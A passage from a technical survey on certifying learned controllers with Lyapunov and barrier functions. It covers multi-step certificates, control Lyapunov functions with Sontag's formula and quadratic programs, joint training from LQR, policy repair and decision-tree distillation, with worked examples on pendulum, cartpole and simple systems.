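where the weights σᵢ(x) are never negative and average at least 1. Setting M = 1 and σ₁ = 1 gives back the ordinary decrease condition.

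The proof depends on the restriction on the weights. If V were at least V(x) at all of the next M states, the weighted average would be at least V(x) too, and the condition would fail. So V must drop below its present value within M steps, and the same argument then applies from the state where it drops. In practice Long and colleagues require the average to be at most (1 − α)V(x), with α = 0.02, so V falls by at least 2 percent each time and its values at these states tend to zero. V can rise between these states, but continuity limits how far the state can stray in M steps, and the limit shrinks as the state nears the target.

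This lets much simpler functions serve as certificates. For the do-nothing controller, the squared distance fails the one-step condition but passes with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step.

For a nonlinear policy, Long and colleagues train a third network to choose the weights at each state. The training loss averages max(0, F) over sampled states, where F is the left-hand side of the condition minus (1 − α)V(x). Because the weights can vary freely from state to state, the network can put nearly all the weight on whichever step has the lowest V. The condition then requires little more than that V be 2 percent lower at some point in the next M steps. This is much easier to satisfy than a decrease at every step, and it is still enough for convergence if it holds at every state.

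### A system with one state variable

Long and colleagues illustrate the method on x′ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², an example they take from a 2017 paper by Postoyan and colleagues. Left alone, the state doubles at each step. The policy that minimizes the discounted cost is linear, and its value function has the form J(x) = px², where p depends on γ. Minimizing u² + γp(2x + u)² over u gives

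x′ = 2x/(1 + γp).

The loop converges when γp is above 1, which is equivalent to γ being above 1/3. With γ = 0.5, the policy is u = −1.28x, and the state shrinks to 0.72 of its value at each step. With γ = 0.2, the policy is u = −0.62x, and the state grows by 38 percent per step. The second policy is still optimal for its reward. The stage cost grows by a factor of 1.91 per step, but its discount weight is multiplied by 0.2 per step, so the total discounted cost stays finite while the state diverges.

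Postoyan and colleagues have a test that looks for a certificate of the form J plus a quadratic residual by solving matrix inequalities. Applied to this system, it certifies the policy only for γ above 0.809. Rearranging the Bellman equation shows where the rest is lost:

J(x′) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ]/γ.

On this system, the test in effect replaces J(x), the exact value function for each γ, with the larger undiscounted cost, 4.24x², and replaces ℓ/γ with x², which ignores the cost of control. It therefore requires 4.24(1 − γ)/γ to be below 1, or γ above 0.809. At γ = 0.5 this expression equals 4.24 and the test fails, even though the true J falls by 48 percent at each step.

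Long and colleagues report that a two-step condition with weights of 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the threshold to 0.623. Looking more steps ahead brings the threshold closer to 1/3. The two-step figure calls for some caution because a matrix inequality appears to have a sign error in at least one version of the paper. With weights of 0 and 2, the test as printed there would also accept γ = 0.2, where the loop diverges.

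These thresholds come from the conservatism of the test, not from any difficulty in the policy. The function V = x² falls whenever the state shrinks, so it certifies every stable case, meaning all γ above 1/3, in a single step. J is a multiple of x² and does the same. The test misses the stable cases between 1/3 and 0.809, and a multi-step condition recovers some of them. A test on a larger system could fail for the same reason, but an engineer would have no such simple function to compare with.

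### Results on the pendulum and cartpole

Long and colleagues applied the learned version to policies trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. On the pendulum, they looked 15 steps ahead and tested 10,000 random states for each policy, all of which satisfied the condition. On the cartpole swing-up, where the pole starts from any angle, they left out the PPO policy because it failed to balance the pole from some starting states. For SAC and TD-MPC, they looked 20 steps ahead and tested 1,000,000 states, all of which satisfied the condition. Training the certificate on one graphics card took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cartpole.

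These results are based on samples, not a formal proof. Suppose a fraction p of the states violates the condition. The chance that n independent random samples include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p of about 3/n. So with 95 percent confidence, violations make up less than 0.03 percent of the pendulum's states and less than 0.0003 percent of the cartpole's.

Those fractions are small, but the bad states could still affect many trajectories. On the pendulum, 0.03 percent of the state space is a patch about 0.17 radians wide and 0.17 radians per second high. For the cartpole, the smaller fraction could be a box that spans 4 percent of the range of each of its four state variables. The location of the patch matters more than its size. If it lay close to the target, every trajectory might have to pass through it, and none would have a guarantee. Bounding the share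 of bad states therefore does not bound the share of starting states from which the policy fails.

One can estimate that second share by simulating complete runs. If 10,000 runs from random starts all reached the target, the same calculation would put the share of failing starts below 0.03 percent without a certificate. Until someone proves the condition, the certificate therefore adds little to ordinary simulation. It is valuable because it gives a verifier something to check, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a policy, a certificate and learned weights together remains computationally hard with existing tools.

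*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which covers certificates for keeping a system out of unsafe states, describes how to turn pointwise checks into a proof by combining them with a limit on how fast the function can change between points. On the pendulum, every state is within 0.07 of a point on a regular grid of 10,000 states. If the slope of F never exceeds L, then showing that F ≤ −0.07L at every grid point proves the condition between the points too. The number of points needed grows quickly as state variables are added, since a million points in four dimensions gives only about 32 along each axis. Near the target, F approaches zero, so it cannot meet the required margin there.

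Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use a finite number of recorded runs, rather than a check of every state, to bound the probability that a loop is stable. Their method doesn't require the loop's equations, and its error term shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. But it assumes that the distribution of states settles at a certain rate, which finite runs can't confirm.

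### Multi-step certificates in joint training

The multi-step condition also works in joint training, where Long and colleagues did complete formal proofs. They took Yang and colleagues' training method, replaced its one-step condition with a multi-step one, and checked the result with the same verifier. Learned weights would have made verification too hard, so they used constant weights chosen by grid search. The table gives the volumes of the certified regions.

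| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

With M = 3 the pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10 percent. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the grid search had nothing to adjust when M = 1. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states at once.

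With constant weights, a multi-step certificate amounts to an ordinary certificate of a more complicated form. For the pendulum with M = 2, the weights were 0.4 and 1.6, so the condition without its 2 percent margin is

0.2V(x(1)) + 0.8V(x(2)) < V(x).

Let W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x(1)). Over one step W changes by 0.2V(x(1)) + 0.8V(x(2)) − V(x), so the condition is equivalent to W decreasing. The engineer gets a richer certificate without training a larger network, because W depends on the closed-loop dynamics through x(1).

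A trajectory that starts in the certified region never leaves it under the one-step condition, but under the multi-step condition it may leave for a few steps and come back. The verifier still checks that the trajectory stays inside the box, so an engineer who needs the system to stay within tight limits has to make the box no larger than those limits.

### A search that can come up empty

A failed search for a certificate usually leaves open whether one exists, but for some systems and some classes of function the question can be settled. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) study systems whose state space divides into pieces, each with dynamics that are linear plus a constant. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, has the same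 structure, and so does the closed loop.

They look for a quadratic certificate V(x) = xᵀPx. Because the policy is fixed, the next state x′ doesn't depend on anything the search can change. The decrease condition at a given state,

x′ᵀPx′ − xᵀPx < 0,

is therefore linear in the entries of P. Each state rules out every P on one side of a flat boundary, and the matrices that survive always form a convex set. Joint training loses this property, because there x′ moves whenever the controller's weights change. This is a real advantage of keeping the policy fixed, although it disappears if the certificate is itself a neural network.

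The do-nothing controller illustrates such a search. Suppose the candidate certificates have the form x₁² + cx₂². The state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), so c must satisfy 4 + 0.25c < c, which means c must exceed 5.33. The state (4/3, 1) raises this lower bound to 7.11, the threshold given in the first section, so no other state can raise it further. If the engineer had allowed only values of c up to 7, the second state alone would prove that none of the candidates is a valid certificate.

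Chen and colleagues choose these states efficiently. In each round, a learner proposes a P near the centre of the remaining set. An exact solver then finds the state where that P most violates the decrease condition, and the resulting inequality rules out that P and a good part of the set. If the valid matrices include a ball of radius r, the search finds one within a number of rounds at most proportional to n³/r², where n is the number of state variables. If the inequalities rule out every P, no quadratic certificate exists on the chosen region. But when none exists, the search isn't guaranteed to stop, because the remaining set can keep shrinking without becoming empty.

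They tested the method on networks trained to imitate model predictive control, a planning method that optimizes over the next several steps before each action. The first network had 30 neurons, learned from 650 of the planner's actions, and controlled an unstable system with two state variables. The reference region was the planner's region of attraction. A quadratic certificate satisfied the decrease condition on a copy of that region scaled to 89 percent, after 10 rounds and about 10 seconds of solver time. When they let V depend on the next state as well as the present one, much as W does above, it satisfied the condition on the full-sized region after 5 rounds and 51 seconds. The second system was a pendulum that could hit an elastic wall. There the quadratic certificate worked at 81 percent scale, and the certificate that used both states worked at full scale, which took 124 seconds.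 The certified region is smaller than these scaled regions, because it is still the largest sublevel set that fits inside.

Both examples have only two state variables and networks of at most 40 neurons, so they don't show that the method would work for the policies people train for robots. An empty set means only that no Lyapunov function in the chosen class works on the chosen region, so an engineer should try a richer class or a smaller region before changing the policy.

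## Learning the certificate first and computing the control from it

Joint training and fixed-policy certification both use a controller and a separate certificate, but the controller network may be unnecessary. With a suitable V and the system's equations, an engineer can find an action at each state that decreases V and apply it. This works only if such an action exists at every state except the target. A function V with this property is called a control Lyapunov function.

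### When some action always works

The theory is simplest in continuous time, for systems in which the action enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Many models of vehicles and robot arms have this form, because forces and torques enter the equations of motion linearly. V then changes at the rate

V̇ = a(x) + b(x)u, with a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g,

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The number a is the rate at which V would change without any action, and b measures how strongly the action affects it. If b isn't zero and u has no limit, a large enough action of the right sign always makes V̇ negative. So only the states where b = 0 need checking, and a must be negative there.

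A cart on a frictionless track with position x₁, velocity x₂ and applied force u obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. The function V = x₁² + x₂² is not a control Lyapunov function for this system, because when the cart is at rest away from the target, a and b are both zero and no force makes V fall at that instant. Adding a cross term fixes this. With V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², b = x₁ + 2x₂, and when b is zero, x₁ = −2x₂ and a = −3x₂².

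Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that if a system has a smooth control Lyapunov function that grows without limit far from the target, some controller brings the system to the target from every state. That controller is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. The proof did not provide a practical way to compute it. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave an explicit formula, which for a single input is

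u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into V̇ gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. Away from the target, the division by b causes no problem near states where b = 0, because a is negative there and almost cancels the square root. This leaves u ≈ −b³/(2|a|), which goes smoothly to zero. To make the controller continuous at the target itself, Sontag also assumes that small actions are enough to make V fall when the state is close to the target.

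Some systems have no smooth control Lyapunov function even though they can reach the target. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) gives the example of a unicycle, which no continuous controller can stabilize at a chosen position and heading. This is an instance of a topological obstacle that Roger Brockett found. Hirschorn's *Lower Bounded Control-Lyapunov Functions* avoids the obstacle by using discontinuous controllers. In continuous time, the obstacle also rules out ordinary neural controllers, which are continuous, so it is no reason to prefer the other two approaches.

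### The smallest action that works

Sontag's formula usually acts even when V would fall by itself. A common alternative is to choose the smallest action that makes V fall at a required rate c. Dawson and colleagues write this as a quadratic program, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ‖u‖² subject to a + bu ≤ −cV.

Without limits on u, we can solve it by hand. If a + cV ≤ 0, V already falls fast enough and the answer is u = 0. Otherwise the action has to contribute at least −(a + cV). The least costly way to do this is to push directly against b, just hard enough to meet the constraint:

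u = −max(0, a + cV) bᵀ/‖b‖².

Consider the system ẋ = x³ + u with V = x²/2 and c = 1. Here a = x⁴ and b = x, so the formula gives u = −x³ − x/2. The action is −1.5 at x = 1 and −9 at x = 2, and the closed loop is ẋ = −x/2, which converges to zero from every initial state. Sontag's formula gives larger actions at the same two states, −2.4 and −16.2, and makes the system converge faster.

The program can have no solution, or give extreme actions, where b is zero or close to it. A control Lyapunov function guarantees that a is negative at b = 0, but not that it is at most −cV. For the cart, a equals −V along the line where b = 0, so the program has a solution there only if c is at most 1. With c = 2, it has no solution on the line and gives extreme actions on either side. At position −2, the action is about +151 when the velocity is 0.99 and −149 when it is 1.01. Sontag's formula gives almost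 zero at both states because it doesn't require V to decrease at a fixed rate.

### Limits on the action

Suppose the motor in the first example can't exceed 4 in either direction. At x = 2 the program needs −9, so it has no solution. No other method would help, because when x is above about 1.59, x³ exceeds 4 and the state grows whatever the controller does. The program stops having a solution sooner, at about x = 1.48, where x³ + x/2 passes 4. Between 1.48 and 1.59, applying −4 still brings the state back, but at first more slowly than c = 1 requires.

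A poor choice of V can also leave the program without a solution. If the force on the cart is limited to 1, and the cart is 5 units from the target and moving away at speed 5, our V rises at a rate of at least 60 under every permitted force, even though the cart can brake and come back. V has to rise at first because it gives too little weight to the distance the cart will cover while braking.

Dawson and colleagues describe a relaxed program that always has a solution. It replaces −cV with −cV + r, where r ≥ 0, and adds a penalty on r to the objective. But if r has to be larger than cV, V can rise, and the guarantee no longer holds.

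It is safer to include the limit in the definition of V. If ‖u‖ can't exceed ū, the best available action lowers V̇ to a − ū‖b‖. Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, therefore checks the condition

a(x) < ū‖b(x)‖

at every state of the region other than the target. In the example this is x⁴ < 4|x|, which gives the limit of 1.59 again. Once the condition holds, a formula that Yuandan Lin and Sontag published in 1991 supplies the control. For one input and a limit of 1 it is

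u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/(b(1 + √(1 + b²))).

This control law keeps |u| below 1 and V decreasing wherever a < |b|. When rescaled to keep |u| below 4, it gives u ≈ −3.9 at x = 1.5, which is enough to overcome x³ ≈ 3.4. The quadratic program has no solution at that state.

### Learning and checking the function

Dawson and colleagues train V without a controller network by solving the relaxed program at 10,000 sampled pendulum states and adjusting V to reduce the average r. This gives only statistical evidence that V is valid.

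Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan combine a verifier with a demonstrator to obtain a proof. The demonstrator is usually a model predictive controller that is too slow to run on the machine. V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. When the verifier finds a state where the current V fails, the demonstrator supplies an action for that state. The learner then requires V to fall under that action and narrows down the coefficients as Chen and colleagues do for a fixed policy. The verifier, however, accepts V if *any* permitted action makes V fall. A bad demonstrator can therefore make the search fail but can't make it accept an invalid V.

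The method handled input limits and systems with up to eight state variables. The largest system, a pair of bicycles, took 46 minutes, and a six-variable model of a hovering fan took 47. An earlier method by the same researchers, which did not use demonstrations, found nothing within two hours on any of the problems. The verifier used polynomial approximations of the dynamics, so the proofs apply to those approximations. On the cartpole, the resulting controller behaved quite differently from the demonstrator, so the method does not certify the demonstrator itself.

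Optimal control offers another source of candidates. Suppose the system incurs cost at the rate Q(x) + Ru², and let J\*(x) be the lowest possible total cost from x, with no discounting. Along the best trajectory, J\* falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, so a smooth J\* is a control Lyapunov function. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

min over u of [Q + Ru² + V̇] = 0,

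and the minimizing action is u = −b/(2R) for a single input. J\* is infinite at states that no controller can bring to the target, which makes it hard to fit with a network. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore learn tanh(0.1J\*), which reaches 1 at those states. Li and colleagues used the same device in joint training, but for the current controller, whereas here the boundary belongs to the best possible one.

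Liu and colleagues train the network to satisfy the transformed equation at 300,000 random states and to match costs computed along individual optimal trajectories. A constraint solver then checks that a is negative where b = 0. On a system with two state variables, they verified a much larger region than those obtained with quadratic, rational and sixth-degree polynomial functions. They also verified the controller given by applying the optimal-control formula to the learned function on nearly all of that region.

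They also found that a network is often unnecessary. For an inverted pendulum on which earlier researchers had trained a network with 1,545 parameters, a quadratic function from the linear approximation was valid at every state, and the solver proved this in 10 milliseconds. For a chain of six masses and springs, with 12 state variables, the proof took less than a second. These results assume a motor of unlimited strength, so the problems are far easier than the weak-motor pendulums in the earlier sections.

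A network that solves the equation only approximately can still come with a guarantee. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (Liu, 2026) uses the residual r = Q + Ru² + V̇, which is zero for an exact solution. If a verifier proves that r ≤ εQ with ε below 1, then V̇ ≤ −(1 − ε)Q, so V falls. If it also proves that r ≥ −εQ, the controller's total cost is at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) above the optimum. For a pendulum with unlimited torque, the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier proved the bound with ε = 0.00022 in about two minutes, which puts the controller within 0.05 percent of optimal. A separate bound on the second derivatives of r extends the proof to the small ball around the target that many methods leave out.

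*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires V to decrease under every disturbance up to a limit that depends on the state, and trains a controller alongside V.

### Training V through a formula for the controller

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, combine this approach with joint training. They start from a linear controller −Kx that works near the target. Let d(x) be the required rate of decrease, and let h = a − bKx + d be the amount by which the linear controller falls short of it. For one input, their controller is

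u = −Kx − b max(0, h)/(b² + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. With K = 0, ε = 0 and d = cV, this is the closed-form solution of the quadratic program. There is no separate controller network, because the action follows from V and d. Both are networks whose form keeps them positive away from the target.

The training loss measures how far V̇ exceeds −d. With the controller substituted into V̇, this excess is hε/(b² + ε) wherever h is positive. It is small unless b is close to zero, so training concentrates on the states that determine whether V is a control Lyapunov function. Pauli and Barreau prove stability close to the target, where −Kx dominates. Global stability requires the excess to stay small enough everywhere else, which they checked on a grid but did not formally verify.

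They tested the method on two systems with two state variables and no input limits, with five training runs on each. On the first, which has a destabilizing cubic force, LQR converged from 8 of 24 starting states and the learned controller from all 24. Half of those states lay outside the training region. On the second, the Van der Pol oscillator, LQR failed from two starting states and the other controllers always converged. The table gives the median energy, median settling time and largest action for starting states inside the training region.

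| Controller, Van der Pol oscillator | Energy | Largest action | Settling time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 15.4 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Sontag's formula, quadratic V | 12.1 | 41.8 | 18.1 |
| Sontag's formula, learned V | 396 | 167 | 7.9 |
| Quadratic program, quadratic V | 49,000 | 7,113 | 28.8 |
| Quadratic program, learned V | 672 | 13,000 | 16.4 |
| Pauli and Barreau, rate reduced far from the target | 166 | 28.7 | 12.6 |

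The action of 7,113 has the same cause as the extreme forces on the cart. Where b = 0, the quadratic V for this oscillator falls at a rate of 0.31V, but the program required 0.54V. On the first system, V falls at 2.17V where b = 0, faster than the required 1.65V, and the largest action was under 10.

Both systems had a known quadratic control Lyapunov function. On the oscillator, applying Sontag's formula to that function gave a controller that used less than a tenth of the learned controller's energy but took longer to settle. The experiments show that the method can find V and a working controller together, but they don't test it on a system for which engineers lack a good V, where it would be most useful.

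### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

An engineer can also use V to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analyze rewards of this kind, which other work had already used to train humanoid robots. In discrete time, their basic cost per step is

ℓ = V(x) + ρ max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)),

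with x′ the next state and ρ the penalty for letting V fall by less than a fraction κ. Suppose some controller can always achieve this fall. Its costs shrink by at least the factor 1 − κ per step, so its discounted total is at most V(x)/(1 − γ(1 − κ)). The optimal cost J(x) can't be higher. Since ℓ is at least V(x), it is also at least (1 − γ(1 − κ))J(x), and putting this into the Bellman equation J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x′) gives

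J(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)J(x).

The optimal policy is therefore stable near the target for every discount factor. This is not true of rewards in general. In the earlier example, x′ = 2x + u, the optimal policy diverged when γ was below 1/3. The reward there included a penalty on effort, u², and such a penalty weakens the new result too. If the penalty on the stabilizing controller's effort is at most mV(x) per step, the same argument needs γ > m/(m + κ). For the example system, V = x² and the controller u = −1.5x give m = 2.25 and κ = 0.75, so the argument guarantees stability for γ above 0.75. The optimal policy can also be stable for γ well below this bound.

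Olkin and colleagues also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with such a reward, and it went from standing to a steady walk. The theorem doesn't directly cover this result, because it concerns convergence to a point and assumes an exactly optimal policy. If a trained policy's actions stay within a known distance of the optimal ones, the state still ends up near the target, but nobody has a verified bound on that distance for a humanoid. A reward built from V removes one reason for a policy to be unstable, but the trained policy still needs its own certificate.

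### What the missing controller network saves

When u has no limits, the verifier only has to examine the states where b = 0, and the condition doesn't involve the controller. The same proof covers Sontag's formula and any other controller that keeps V falling, so the engineer can switch between them. In joint training and fixed-policy certification, changing the controller's weights requires a new proof. Input limits remove most of this advantage, because the verifier must check a < ū‖b‖ throughout the region. Joint training handles limits more directly by putting the clamp inside the controller, and an already trained policy usually respects its limits too.

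At run time, a trained policy needs one pass through its network and no model of the system. Computing the control from V requires the gradient of V and the values of f and g at the current state. This takes little computation with a closed formula, but if several inputs have separate limits, the controller may have to solve a small optimization problem at every step. An error in the model then changes the actions as well as weakening the proof. The computed action can also jump where b is near zero, whereas a policy network with the usual activation functions is continuous for any weights.

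A digital controller holds each action until the next step, which adds a further difficulty. At x = 2 in the first example, the quadratic program gives u = −9, which makes V fall at that instant. If the controller held this action for 0.6 seconds, the state would pass through the target and beyond −2, and V would end up higher than it began. The engineer can shorten the step or impose the decrease condition on the next state, V(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). But V(f(x, u)) is generally a nonlinear function of u, so the condition no longer leads to a quadratic program with a closed-form solution. Joint training avoids solving for u at run time, because the controller network outputs an action directly and the verifier has already checked the state that follows.

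## Changing a trained policy until it can be certified

An engineer can modify a trained policy that fails certification instead of discarding it. Joint training can start from that policy and adjust it along with V, or a repair program can change only the actions that violate the proof's conditions. Both methods are meant to preserve the behavior learned through reinforcement learning or imitation, except where it prevents certification. However, most joint training under Lyapunov conditions starts from a linear controller, and few studies have measured how much of a starting policy remains afterward.

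### Why joint training needs a controller that already works

With a poor start, training may flatten V instead of improving the controller. Take the earlier system x′ = 2x + u, with u = −kx and V = px². If V must fall by a tenth per step, the loss at x is

p[(2 − k)² − 0.9]x²

wherever this is positive. At k = 0 the state doubles at each step. Gradient descent can lower the loss by raising k, which helps, or by lowering p, which only flattens V. It does both at once, and the gradient on k is proportional to p, so the controller learns more slowly as V flattens. If p starts at 1 and the steps are small, k reaches a stabilizing value in time. If p starts at 0.9, V becomes completely flat when k is only 0.78. The loss is then zero, but the state still grows by 22 percent per step.

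A lower limit on p, like the ε in the certificates of Yang and colleagues, prevents the collapse, but k may then change very slowly during training. Starting from a good k avoids the problem. LQR with equal weights on state and effort gives k = 1.62, where the loss is zero for every p.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli attribute the failures of random starts to the controller, because a randomly initialized network is highly nonlinear and may make the closed loop unstable. This impedes training even when V is positive by construction. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports that random starts often fail on systems with many state variables, so its method also starts from LQR.

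### From a linear regulator to a certified network

Ledesma Martin and Pauli train in three phases:

1. The controller network learns to reproduce the LQR action at sampled states.
2. The controller stays fixed while V learns to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for it.
3. The controller and V go through rounds of counterexample-guided training together until an exact solver accepts them.

Phase 2 is fixed-policy certification without the final proof. It gives V a reasonable shape before the controller starts to move.

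The table shows the average areas they certified over five runs, on the box used for training and after the solver extended the box without retraining.

| Form of V | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, extended | Path tracking, training box | Path tracking, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network kept between two quadratics | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24 |
| Convex network plus a small distance term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13 |
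| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Fixed quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 56 |

These runs took one to four and a half minutes on average. The fixed quadratic was the fastest on both systems and always passed the solver's check in the first round, while the ordinary network needed more than five rounds on average. With the fixed quadratic, V was given and only the controller was trained to suit it.

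Ledesma Martin and Pauli also kept V closer to a simple quadratic by narrowing the gap between the two quadratics that bound the network. In single runs without a time limit, this raised the extended areas to 1,511 for the pendulum and 27 for path tracking.

A linear controller is a suitable starting point for both systems. The pendulum's motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. If the motor were too weak to lift the pendulum directly, a policy from reinforcement learning would be a more natural starting point, because LQR doesn't plan the swing-up.

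### Starting from a reinforcement learning policy

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) start from such policies in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. Their learner updates the policy as well as the certificate, so the method does not certify a fixed policy, despite the paper's title. They prove that the state of a system with random disturbances has probability at least ρ of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe set, which is a different property from stability.

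Badings and colleagues use a certificate V that is at most 1 at the starting states, at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe states, and falls on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. A trajectory can become unsafe only if V rises from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ), and the chance of this is at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 99.9999 percent, V has to reach a million at the unsafe states. Checking such a steep function requires a very fine grid, so they train its logarithm, which only has to reach 13.8.

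On four problems with two state variables, they proved this probability in one to three minutes on average, starting from policies trained for less than 30 seconds. Two problems with three state variables took five to nine minutes, though one reached only 99.99 percent. On a problem with four state variables, five of ten runs succeeded within 90 minutes, also at 99.99 percent.

They then tested starting policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, trained for 10,000 to a million steps. Longer training tended to make certification slightly slower, and sometimes too slow to finish within half an hour. On one problem, policies trained with the algorithm SAC took 245 seconds to certify after 10,000 steps and 316 seconds after a million. With different settings for the certification loss, at least three of ten runs with the longer-trained policies took more than half an hour, which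 counted as a failure.

Badings and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method is reasonably robust to the input policy. But if 10,000 steps of training are as good a start as a million, the certification loop may be producing much of the final policy's behaviour. They report run times but not how much the loop changed the policies, so we can't tell from their results.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable result for stability, which would mean fine-tuning a reinforcement learning policy under Lyapunov conditions until a verifier accepts it. Long and colleagues certified reinforcement learning policies on samples, and they list refining policies with their multi-step condition as future work.

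### Repair without a model

In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) repair a policy without using the system's equations. They run the policy, watch for violations of a certificate's conditions, and retrain the policy and certificate on the states where violations occur. Their main certificate is a barrier function, which is negative at unsafe states and can't fall below zero along a trajectory if its value starts above zero. The method also works with Lyapunov functions.

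The main test was a delivery drone with eight state variables flying among 1,024 others. Its policy had been trained jointly with a certificate, without a proof, rather than by reinforcement learning. The drone initially spent 93.99 percent of its time outside the unsafe set. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61 percent. Retraining on certificate violations as well raised it to 99.13 percent, even though the monitor collected fewer states (548 against 878). One likely reason is that a certificate violation can occur while the drone can still avoid a collision, whereas a better action may come too late once the drone is in the unsafe set.

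Because the equations are unknown, the result is not a proof, and the retrained policy could be worse than the original. Yu and colleagues never saw this happen, but they recommend the method only for policies that are already safe at least 90 percent of the time. Their main results don't include how long the repair took or how much it changed the policy.

### Changing only the actions that break the proof

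Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, measure the change to the controller. Their controllers learn by gradient descent but divide the state space into many small cells and take one constant action in each. A repair can therefore replace the action in one cell without changing any other.

The cell to change can be hard to find because the mistake may come well before the accident. Suppose a car is 7 metres from an obstacle and moves 3 metres per step, and each step of braking shortens the next step by 1 metre. If the car coasts for one step, it is 4 metres away and still moving at 3 metres per step. Even if it then brakes fully, it is 1 metre away after the next step and hits the obstacle on the one after. If it brakes from the start, it stops 1 metre short. The repair therefore has to change the action at 7 metres, although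 the collision comes three steps later.

The repair program computes boxes containing every state the closed loop can reach. When a box touches the unsafe set, the program searches for another action that avoids it. If none works, it goes back a step and searches for an action that leaves a safe way to continue. It also records states from which no available action prevents a collision, so later searches can avoid them. A solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs together, preferring actions close to the original ones. Kresse and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with the answer "unknown".

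They compared it with fine-tuning on a cruise control problem, where a car must not hit the one ahead. For some methods, they specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable.

| Method | Told the unavoidable states | Certified | Time (s) | Policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of single cells | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8% |
| Repair of single cells | No | Yes | 19 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 | 97% |
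| Fine-tuning an ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| Further reinforcement learning, ordinary network | No | No | 47 | 41% |

The 97 percent is striking because the fine-tuning data included safe actions from the original controller to limit unintended changes. Fine-tuning also changed the action nine times as much, on average, as the cell repairs did. The ordinary networks were safer to begin with, so their rows are not directly comparable.

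On a car navigation problem, the program took 42 seconds and changed only 39 cells. The original controller had caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but those runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. The repairs may have removed rare dangers, or they may only have compensated for the verifier's overestimate of where the car could go. Changing a policy until it can be certified can therefore alter behaviour that was already safe.

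These proofs establish safety, but the same repairs would not generally give a Lyapunov certificate. A controller that takes a constant action throughout the cell around the target can't respond to small deviations there. In the system x′ = 2x + u, the constant action that holds the target is zero, so any small deviation doubles at each step until the state leaves the cell. The controller may then push the state back, but it never settles at the target.

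### Copying the policy into a simpler form

Distillation trains a simpler policy to imitate the original and verifies the copy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree. The tree chooses an action by comparing state variables with thresholds, one at a time. The network labels the states the tree visits with the actions it would take, and training concentrates on the states where a wrong action would reduce the reward most.

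This weighting matters because agreement with the teacher can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which one policy disagrees with the teacher at a single state and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still uses plain agreement, measured as the share of 20,000 held-out states at which the tree and the network choose the same action. Even when that share is high, a proof about the tree does not automatically apply to the network.

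On the cartpole, a tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward. Using a linear approximation of the dynamics, Bastani and colleagues proved that the tree keeps the pole up for ten steps. They then tried to prove stability and found that neither the tree nor the original network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall.

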